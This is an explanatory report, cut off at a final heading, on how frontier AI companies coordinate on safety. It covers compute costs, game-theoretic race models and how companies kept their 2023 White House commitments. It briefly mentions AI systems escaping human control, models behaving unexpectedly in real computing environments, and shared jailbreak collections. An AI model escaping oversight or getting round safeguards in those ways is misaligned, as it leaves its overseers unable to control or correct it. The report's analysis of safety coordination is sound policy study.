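# Safety coordination among frontier AI developers, 2023–2026

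## Who the frontier developers are and what coordinating on safety means

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models. They coordinate on safety when they try together to limit the dangers of those models, even as they compete for customers, researchers and chips. They are concerned with large-scale dangers, namely cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. The public record begins in July 2023, when several companies made safety promises at the White House and launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The record currently runs to early December 2026.

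There are few frontier developers, and writers on AI policy have often thought this would make it easier for the companies to agree on common safety measures. Others expect it to make their rivalry fiercer.

### The companies and the price of entry

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most generally capable of the day. Seven American companies matter most. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has a unit named Meta Superintelligence Labs. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok. SpaceX has since bought xAI, which is now often called SpaceXAI. Microsoft and Amazon train their own models, but the data centres they rent to OpenAI and Anthropic are at least as important.

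The leading models are close in capability. In his weekly survey of the field, *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra equalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of general capability and trailed it by three points on another.

What keeps the list short is mainly the price of computing power, or "compute" in the field's shorthand. Developers need it to run experiments, to train models and to answer users' requests. They get it from specialised processors such as Nvidia's H100, which also serves as the unit of account. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated how much the five largest American developers were using in December 2025, and published the figures in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026):

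| Developer | Compute in use, in H100 equivalents (median estimate) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges are wide, especially for Google and Meta, because outsiders can only guess how those two companies divide their chips between the AI laboratory and other uses. The growth in capacity is clearer. OpenAI's rose about seventeenfold in two years, and the company has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic's costs became public in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus to sell shares. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, and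 Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), estimated that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. A newcomer would have to find money on that scale before it had a leading product to sell.

Developers also commit to computing costs years in advance. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Reuters put Anthropic's expected spending at no less than $518 billion over a decade, with about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable or due regardless of use. MarketWatch put the figure at up to $807 billion by including potential spending. These contracts affect safety because a developer that stops training for a month still pays for most of the chips, unless it can turn them over to paying customers. Anthropic perhaps could, since it told investors that demand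 exceeds its compute, but a company with idle capacity could not.

Some frontier developers rent computing power from their rivals. Anthropic rents from Google and Amazon, and it has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion over terms that extend into 2029, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Enough chips still exist for another developer to compete if someone pays to rent them, since the five leading developers together probably use less than half of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

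DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers are outside most of the arrangements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) still counts the leading Chinese laboratories as frontier developers, giving them as its example of developers with fewer resources whose models compete worldwide. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, and no later agreement can recall them. METR, an evaluation organisation, listed twelve companies with published safety rules in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and none is Chinese. The Frontier Model Forum has no Chinese members either. In testimony in June 2026,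 its executive director, Meserole (2026), named six members, which did not include xAI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

### Why a small number might help, and why it might hurt

The claim examined here is that a few actors can agree on safety, monitor one another and hold back more easily than many can. Parts of it appear in proposals for regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that when a small number of firms build the frontier systems, the law can track what they do without a large increase in the state's capacity. It adds that much safety work needs technical research and scarce compute, so developers who share information might save effort. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) considers a rule requiring developers to submit a structured argument that a model is safe, and expects enforcement to cost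 less and reviews to be faster if the rule covers only a few developers. Both works assume an outside authority. A regulator's ability to monitor five firms doesn't show that the firms can monitor each other, because rivals have no right to inspect one another and have obvious commercial motives for wanting to.

Even if the frontier developers agreed to hold back, a deal among so few might not be enough. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about AI competition. In early games, teams that neither had advanced AI research nor governed those who did had few options and seldom changed the outcome much. If the world resembles the game, a deal between a handful of companies and their governments would include most of the actors that matter. But this is weak evidence, because a game's design determines how much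 its minor players can do.

*Beyond Monoliths* (2025) draws the opposite lesson from concentration. Companies that expect the maker of the best general model to take most of the market have an incentive to test less, report fewer risks and release sooner. A race to the bottom is a process in which each competitor cuts safety because the others do or might, and formal models describe it mathematically. The pressure is plausibly stronger when competitors are close, because a developer whose rival is three index points behind can lose the lead by delaying a release for a month.

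More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a joint statement in the summer of 2026 saying that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for coordinating across the frontier do not exist yet (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will otherwise slow down only along with the industry. On his reading, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

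Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, grants that the race to the bottom is real but argues that there is also a race to the top, in which one company's good practice pushes rivals to match it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, uses hiring to explain how this works. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He concedes that the effect is strongest for the company in the lead, but that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Amodei is an interested party, and only cases of practices that spread could support his account.

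Some writers reject the premise that there are only a few actors. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) counts universities, states and open-source communities alongside the companies, and describes the number of actors as large and growing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that only the four or five biggest technology companies, with their compute partners, could work at the frontier in 2024. The right count depends largely on the danger in question. The short list is right for training the next flagship model, because few companies can afford the compute. But if a smaller model that anyone can download poses the same danger, an agreement among seven companies leaves many others free to build it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* also leaves open whether the number of frontier developers will stay so low.

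### A ladder of coordination

"Coordination" can mean anything from similar press statements to a joint halt in training. The ladder below lists six forms, starting with the voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep.

| Rung | What the companies do | Public evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel promises | Several companies each make a similar voluntary commitment | Dated texts from at least two companies that contain the same duty |
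| Public disclosure | Each company publishes its test results, risks and incidents | Documents that an outsider can compare across companies, unwelcome findings included |
| Private exchange of information | Companies tell each other about threats and flaws that they keep from the public | A signed agreement, and at least one case with a sender, a receiver and a resulting change |
| Testing each other's models | One developer runs safety tests on another's model | A report that names the models, the tests and the access, ideally from both sides |
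| Common standards with outside checks | Several companies accept one written standard and let an outsider verify it | The standard, the assessor's name and terms of access, and findings that the company cannot suppress |
| Mutual restraint | Two or more companies delay or limit training or release, each because the others do so too | Terms on who holds back what and until when, and a check that they did |

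The order roughly follows how much each step demands of a company and how far the company has to trust the others. Companies can skip steps or take several at once.

On 12 September 2026, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). By the tests above, they had only made parallel promises. Four days later, Huamani and Chan (2026) observed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow development of their models at any time, and listed competition and profit among the obstacles.

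Developers make more demanding promises in their safety frameworks, which are published rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they must do when a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Amazon's and xAI's frameworks gave conditions for halting deployment but not development.

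Disclosure means that a company reports its results as well as its rules. Developers usually do this in a system card (or model card), a document published with a model that reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Unfavorable results are better evidence of disclosure than favorable ones. On 30 November 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on recent encryption standards, though the attack would take impractical amounts of computing power (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). This disclosure gave rivals and cryptographers information they could act on.

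A cross-evaluation is a safety test that one developer runs on another developer's model. In July 2026, Musk argued for a version in which competitors would get early access to a model before its release to look for security risks, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Such a proposal does not count on the ladder until somebody runs a test and publishes the result.

Common standards need a shared text and an outsider who can check whether developers follow it. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-wide body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place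 in banks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same. If each company chooses its own assessor and writes its own terms, the two will have made similar but separate promises, not adopted a common standard.

Most talk of restraint in 2026 is about pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. A company can pace itself alone, but mutual restraint requires at least two companies and something that ties each one's conduct to the other's. In his September plan, Amodei assigned mutual restraint to companies in democratic countries and left authoritarian states to diplomacy. He warned that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

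### Two difficulties in reading the record

Much of what the companies tell each other stays confidential. All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after the Forum had spent about a year working out the scope with the members' experts and lawyers (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The agreement covers flaws in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and abilities that could do large-scale harm, according to the Forum's page *FMF Information Sharing*. In February 2026 the Forum announced in its *Progress Update* that members had shared such information, including collections of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's safeguards. Outsiders can't tell from such a summary how much was shared, between whom, or what changed afterwards.

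Developers have good reasons for this secrecy, because published jailbreaks help attackers and lists of weaknesses help competitors. As a result, a lack of public reports is weak evidence of whether they share information privately. The public record probably understates private exchange and overrepresents promises, which companies make in order to be heard. A report of success from the members' own association is some evidence of coordination, and stronger evidence if an outsider can trace even one case from warning to fix.

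The other difficulty is that a company can act safely without any agreement. In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities.) He said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted stronger safeguards first, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). This restraint presumably required some sacrifice, and it went further than Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus a month earlier would suggest. But Amodei himself calls the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral", so the delay is not evidence of mutual restraint.

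Companies may also act alike because they have all seen the same events. Business Standard attributes the agreement among AI leaders in September 2026 partly to recent incidents in which existing models behaved unexpectedly in real computing environments. Companies may also imitate one another, and Amodei's "race to the top" would work through recruits and customers without any agreement between companies.

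Better evidence of coordination is a written link between the companies, such as a joint text or a condition that refers to the other side. One example is a competitor-contingent clause, a term in a safety commitment that makes a company's duty depend on what its rivals do, though it can weaken the duty as easily as strengthen it. Conduct after a breach is also evidence. If one company resumes an activity they had all stopped and the others follow within days, they were probably watching each other all along. Quick releases should be interpreted as cautiously as restraint, because a release that comes a day after a rival's may be a response to it, or the company may have set the date months before.

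## What race models predicted about a small number of competitors

Researchers began to model AI races mathematically about ten years before the companies made their first joint promises. The models predict how competitors should behave if the fear of a race to the bottom is right, so they can be tested against what the companies later did. Most of them imply that a small number of competitors is safer, for two separate reasons. In a single race without any agreement, having fewer teams usually leaves a bigger gap between the leader and the runner-up, so the leader can be more cautious. When the competition lasts for years, a small group can keep an agreement more easily.

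### A single race with no agreement

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) set out a model that later researchers still dispute. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random, with every value between 0 and an upper limit µ equally likely, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

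A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a working AI, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The upper limit on skill, µ, sets how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. When µ is 1, the best possible team leads the worst possible team by exactly as much as a team gains from dropping every precaution.

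Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and the expected payoff from winning exceeds that from losing by safety times enmity (*e*). The same cut makes a disaster more likely in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when safety equals µ/(*en*), and safety is capped at 1.

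If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1. Less capable teams therefore take more risk.

If every team's capability is public, only the top two teams matter. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety *s*. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which makes its payoff from winning about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. The runner-up therefore gains by overtaking only when *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ/*e*. If the leader's safety were above Δ/*e*, the runner-up would undercut it and the leader would have to cut its own safety in reply. So the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues state this result without the intermediate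 algebra, and the derivation here confirms it.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2, its safety at enmity 1 is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. At enmity 0.5, its safety doubles to 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent.

The number of teams affects the risk because more teams mean a smaller lead on average. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly from 0 to µ, the expected gap between the top two of n teams is µ/(n + 1). For µ = 1, that is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. At enmity 1, the leader's average safety equals this gap, so the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. At enmity 0.5, the risk with two teams is 42 per cent. Dividing the expected lead by enmity would imply only 33 per cent, but a lead above 0.5 adds no further safety and so can't offset the races with a very small lead. With five teams, leads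 above 0.5 are rare, and the difference is only half a percentage point.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

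Later evidence can test the directions of these results, but the figures are not forecasts, because µ = 1 is an arbitrary choice and every risk falls as skill becomes more important. There is also no way to convert the few index points between today's leading models into a value of Δ.

More information and more teams do not always increase the risk. According to the paper's abstract, danger increases the more teams know about each other, but this is always true only in comparison with complete ignorance. At enmity 0.5 in the table, two teams are safer when all capabilities are public than when each knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if capabilities are private and skill matters a great deal. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four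 others.

### Why a few repeated players might keep an agreement

The teams in that race model meet only once and can't punish each other, whereas companies that release new AI models several times a year can. Economists have studied this kind of repeated competition for decades in markets where firms would like to keep prices high. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), written for the European Commission, works through the standard example.

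Suppose *n* firms sell the same product at the same cost. If all of them keep the price high, they share a profit π in each period, and each earns π/n. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes all of π once. The others then drop their prices to cost, and nobody earns a profit again. Whether undercutting pays depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one euro of profit in the next period. Keeping the price high is worth (π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = π/(n(1 − δ)) to each firm. This is at least π when δ is at least 1 − 1/n, so a firm then gains nothing by undercutting.

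The threshold rises with the number of firms because each has a smaller share of the market to lose and more to gain by undercutting the others. *Repeated play and collusion in an N-firm Bertrand oligopoly* (2015) also points out that the threshold rises if the market may disappear. If the game has a chance *q* of ending after each period, firms weight the next period's profit by δ(1 − q) instead of δ, and the discount factor they need rises from 1 − 1/n to (1 − 1/n)/(1 − q).

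| Players | Discount factor needed if the game never ends | With a 10% chance of ending each period | With a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | out of reach |
| 10 | 0.90 | out of reach | out of reach |

"Out of reach" means that the threshold discount factor is 1 or higher. Any firm that prefers money now to money later has a discount factor below 1, so it can't meet that threshold. Once the chance of ending reaches 1/*n* per period, *n* players can't sustain this agreement, however patient they are.

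In AI safety, costly testing corresponds to the high price, and an early release corresponds to undercutting. A "period" is the time the other developers need to notice cheating and respond. If five developers need a year to detect cheating, and see a 20 per cent chance that the race will be decided within that year, they are already at the limit for sustaining cooperation. The comparison also understates the incentive to cheat, because a price-cutter gains for only one period, whereas a developer that cheats might gain a lasting lead and could itself end the race.

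Ivaldi and colleagues say that the theory identifies which agreements are possible but hardly predicts whether a given industry will reach one. In the textbook version, a firm whose discount factor is barely above the threshold should cooperate as reliably as one far above it. Bruttel tested this in an experiment on pairs of price-setting firms and found that a higher threshold made collusion less likely, which supports treating the numbers in the table as a rough scale of difficulty.

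Market share also affects whether a firm keeps to an agreement. In a two-firm market, a firm with share *s* needs a discount factor of at least 1 − *s* to do so, which makes a company with 20 per cent as tempted to cheat as one of five equal firms. Ivaldi and colleagues caution that unequal shares usually reflect underlying differences in cost or quality, which also make agreement harder. They add that low barriers to entry weaken the threat of punishment, because new entrants would reduce the profits anyway.

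Armstrong's model and the pricing model therefore have similar implications for the number of competitors, but differ on the effects of parity and visibility. Closely matched competitors are dangerous in Armstrong's model because the leader has no margin for caution, while in the pricing model they are the best placed to cooperate. Seeing what rivals are doing may lead competitors to cut corners in a single race, but in a repeated one it lets them punish whoever breaks an agreement. A small group of closely matched companies could therefore be either the worst case or the most promising one, depending on whether they can make and enforce an agreement.

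### When cooperation pays

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked what would make such an agreement likely. They described a race to the bottom as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each expects to do better by cutting corners. In their sense, companies cooperate by maintaining an acceptable level of spending on safety, security and social impact, and can still compete over everything else.

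Askell and colleagues name five conditions that favour cooperation: the companies trust one another (high trust), they gain a great deal if all cooperate (shared upside), a company loses little by cooperating when the others don't (low exposure), a company gains little by cheating when the others cooperate (low advantage), and all of them lose heavily if everybody cheats (shared downside). Apart from trust, the conditions correspond to the payoffs in a repeated game, so policy can work on them separately. For example, an insurance scheme for companies that delay would reduce exposure even if it did nothing for trust.

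"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" proposes four strategies: correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening development to suitable oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to safety standards. Drug companies also profit from speed, but the paper argues that they don't race to the bottom because regulation, liability and market pressure have already made safety failures expensive in established industries. These pressures raise minimum safety standards to a level most people accept. On this account, the weakness of such pressures in AI matters as much as the number of AI companies.

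The paper acknowledges that its argument depends on being first bringing at least a moderate advantage. In many industries it doesn't, because a later entrant can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. The paper adds that a front-runner with a large lead has less reason to trade safety for speed, as in Armstrong's model. If progress is very rapid, the contest starts to resemble a game played once, and the companies have less reason to cooperate.

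*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two opposing effects on when companies release AI products. First-mover advantages cause premature deployment, but companies may also wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experience with a risky product. Delay is therefore an unreliable sign that a developer is acting on conscience or on an agreement with rivals.

### How information and safety research change the result

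Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, changed Armstrong's assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin. They made winning partly a matter of luck and varied how decisive a small lead is. When capabilities are public, rivals who find that they are far apart compete less, and rivals who find that they are close cut corners. The second effect outweighs the first only when small leads nearly always win. When luck matters more, public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than private knowledge. Emery and colleagues also let the loser's AI cause harm, which made the race more dangerous, partly because each side relied on the other's precautions.

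Luck probably plays a large part in AI research. But a release race between companies with almost identical models may still be decisive if customers move to whichever company is slightly ahead, so the original warning remains relevant.

Two papers by the economists Fudenberg and Koh focus on what competitors can observe about each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms advance until each decides to stop for good, and further progress raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that its own stop will lead the other to stop too. The paper notes that this argument extends to any number of firms, which suggests that visibility can matter more than having few competitors. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever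 stops and disaster is certain. Trust also matters, because when each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, sufficiently low trust leads to ruin in every equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published after the chief executives' calls for pacing that September, let firms slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible only while the leading model is ahead of it. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. If the disaster rate is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

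- With λ below (1 − g)(α − β), firms race, and permanent pacing from level positions at the safety limit is not an equilibrium.
- With λ between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so expectations decide.
- With λ above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and a disaster rate of 0.3, the outcome depends on the speed of safety research. At half of top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, both above the disaster rate, and the firms race. At nine tenths of top speed, the cutoffs drop to 0.1 and 0.2, and the firms keep pace with safety research. Faster safety research helps because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less growth. In this model, even two firms race when the danger is low, so having few competitors does not by itself prevent a race.

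The same paper also considers the case where each firm's newest capabilities stay hidden until deployment. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. For intermediate risks, pacing can be sustained only if capabilities stay hidden for a short enough time. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator could shorten this delay, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong's model would recommend when enmity is high.

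*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a fixed pool of industry resources between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of disaster. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a disaster would also hit a firm that stayed out, so it may as well try to win. The article adds that if a company can credibly commit to going slower, this should lead its competitors to slow down too.

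*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence on how people behave in such games. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid better. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. They attribute unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour, the fear of falling behind and the participants' taste for risk. However, each player's risk fell only on that player, and a company board has more time and advice, and more money at stake, than a participant in an experiment.

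### Predictions that the record can test

1. A narrower lead lowers safety. On the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leading developer tests for less time or releases with weaker safeguards as a rival draws level. If its safety work stays constant or grows, the prediction fails.
2. When another company reaches the frontier, the existing ones move resources from safety to speed, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect. Stable or rising safety shares after an entry would count against this.
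3. Developers cut more corners against a rival whose victory they fear than against one they trust. Similar responses to both would suggest that enmity matters little.
4. Better knowledge of rivals' unreleased models makes restraint last longer, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Armstrong's model points the other way when enmity is high and the companies turn out to be close: disclosure should then be followed by shorter testing.
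5. Mutual restraint collapses soon after a visible breach, because the threat of retaliation is what held it together. It would be hard to explain in these terms if the other companies kept holding back for months.
6. Commitments loosen as companies come to believe that the race will soon be decided, for instance by recursive self-improvement. Tighter commitments at such a time would refute the repeated-game argument in its simple form.
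7. A credible slowdown by one company leads its rivals to slow down. Rivals that keep to their release dates, or bring them forward, would contradict it.
8. Cooperation begins where cheating gains little and trusting costs little. By the conditions of Askell and colleagues, companies should exchange warnings about attacks well before they delay releases for one another, and the reverse order would be evidence against those conditions.
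9. Companies become readier to pace together when they see a higher risk of disaster or when safety research speeds up. If serious incidents leave their willingness to accept joint limits unchanged, the shared danger is not working as these models assume.

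## The White House commitments of 2023 and how far companies kept them

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven American companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection AI, maker of the chatbot Pi. President Biden said the companies had a "fundamental obligation" to make sure their products were safe. All seven accepted the same text, so the commitments are a clear case of parallel promises, the lowest level of coordination.

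Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and said an executive order on AI was coming. Apple joined in July 2024. Nobody has publicly named xAI as a signatory, and FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* could not establish whether the White House had ever asked it to join.

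### What the companies promised

Most of the eight commitments are things a company can do without its rivals.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Does it need other companies? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | To have staff and outside experts attack new models in search of dangers, from weapons and hacking to self-replication and bias | No |
| 2. Information sharing | To work toward exchanging information on risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and to join a forum on common standards | Yes |
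| 3. Model-weight security | To protect unreleased weights (a model's trained parameters) against theft and leaks, including by insiders | No |
| 4. Third-party reporting | To reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses | No |
| 5. Provenance | To mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them | Partly, for a shared technical framework |
| 6. Public reporting | To publish each model's capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and safety tests | No |
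| 7. Research on societal risks | To study bias, privacy and safety, protect children and empower trust and safety teams | No |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | To support AI work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and to educate workers and citizens | No |

The second commitment is loosely worded. Companies must join a forum, but they need only "work toward" exchanging information, which the forum "can facilitate". A company could join, tell its rivals nothing and still claim to have kept the commitment. Nothing elsewhere in the commitments requires a company to delay a model, whatever its tests find. This fits the prediction drawn from Askell and colleagues that warnings come before restraint.

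The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and it listed GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as the standard. Read literally, it did not cover models that only matched these. Most of the September signatories did not compete at the frontier, which may be why the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

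No one was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press reported that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable (*White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, PBS, 2023).

### How the signatories scored

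*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive assessment of whether companies had kept the commitments. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven for each commitment, and scored all 16 signatories on every indicator. A company scored 1 if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if they did not. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, the researchers assessed the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

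Two of the four researchers scored every case independently, and the whole group settled the disagreements. The two scorers agreed in 363 of the 480 cases, or 75.6 per cent, which the paper calls substantial. But since about half of the final scores are ones, two people scoring at random would have agreed in about half the cases. The vague wording of the commitments caused much of the disagreement, so a difference of a point or two between companies means little.

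Together the companies earned 256 of the 480 points, an average of 53.3 per cent. (The abstract gives 52, 53 or 54 per cent, depending on the version.) Early signatories did much better than later ones:

| Signed | Companies and their scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 44.6% |
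| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13.3% |

Apple had five months before the cut-off, while both of the larger groups had at least 15. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suit the first group's business better. Inflection's score supports this explanation, since the company signed on the first day but did no better than Adobe. The other six July signatories are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. They average 74.4 per cent, against 40.7 per cent for the remaining ten companies.

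The rubric slightly favours Forum members, because membership alone earned them two points for information sharing. Without those two indicators, the averages are 73 per cent for members and 42 per cent for the other companies, so the gap hardly narrows. But the six members are also among the largest or best-funded AI developers, with the most staff to test models and write reports, so the scores can't separate the effect of membership from the effect of size.

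OpenAI's 25 points included full marks in four areas. It earned all three points for red-teaming because the system card for o1 described tests by staff and outsiders in every risk area on the White House's list. It earned all four for information sharing because it belonged to the Forum and to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, and gave the Institute access to new models before and after release. The other two areas were third-party reporting (two points) and provenance (four).

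OpenAI lost points on the other four commitments. It scored two out of three for weight security because the researchers found no evidence of a programme to detect insider threats, though the company had described secure research environments and a service that controls access to weights. It scored five out of seven for public reporting because the o1 card did not describe the model's limitations comprehensively and the usage policy listed forbidden uses but no suitable ones. It scored three out of four for research on societal risks because it had a safety and security committee but said nothing about empowering a trust and safety team. No company scored any points for helping citizens to understand AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had started a $2 million fund for AI literacy, but its description covered what AI can do, not its limits or effects.

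### Strong and weak commitments

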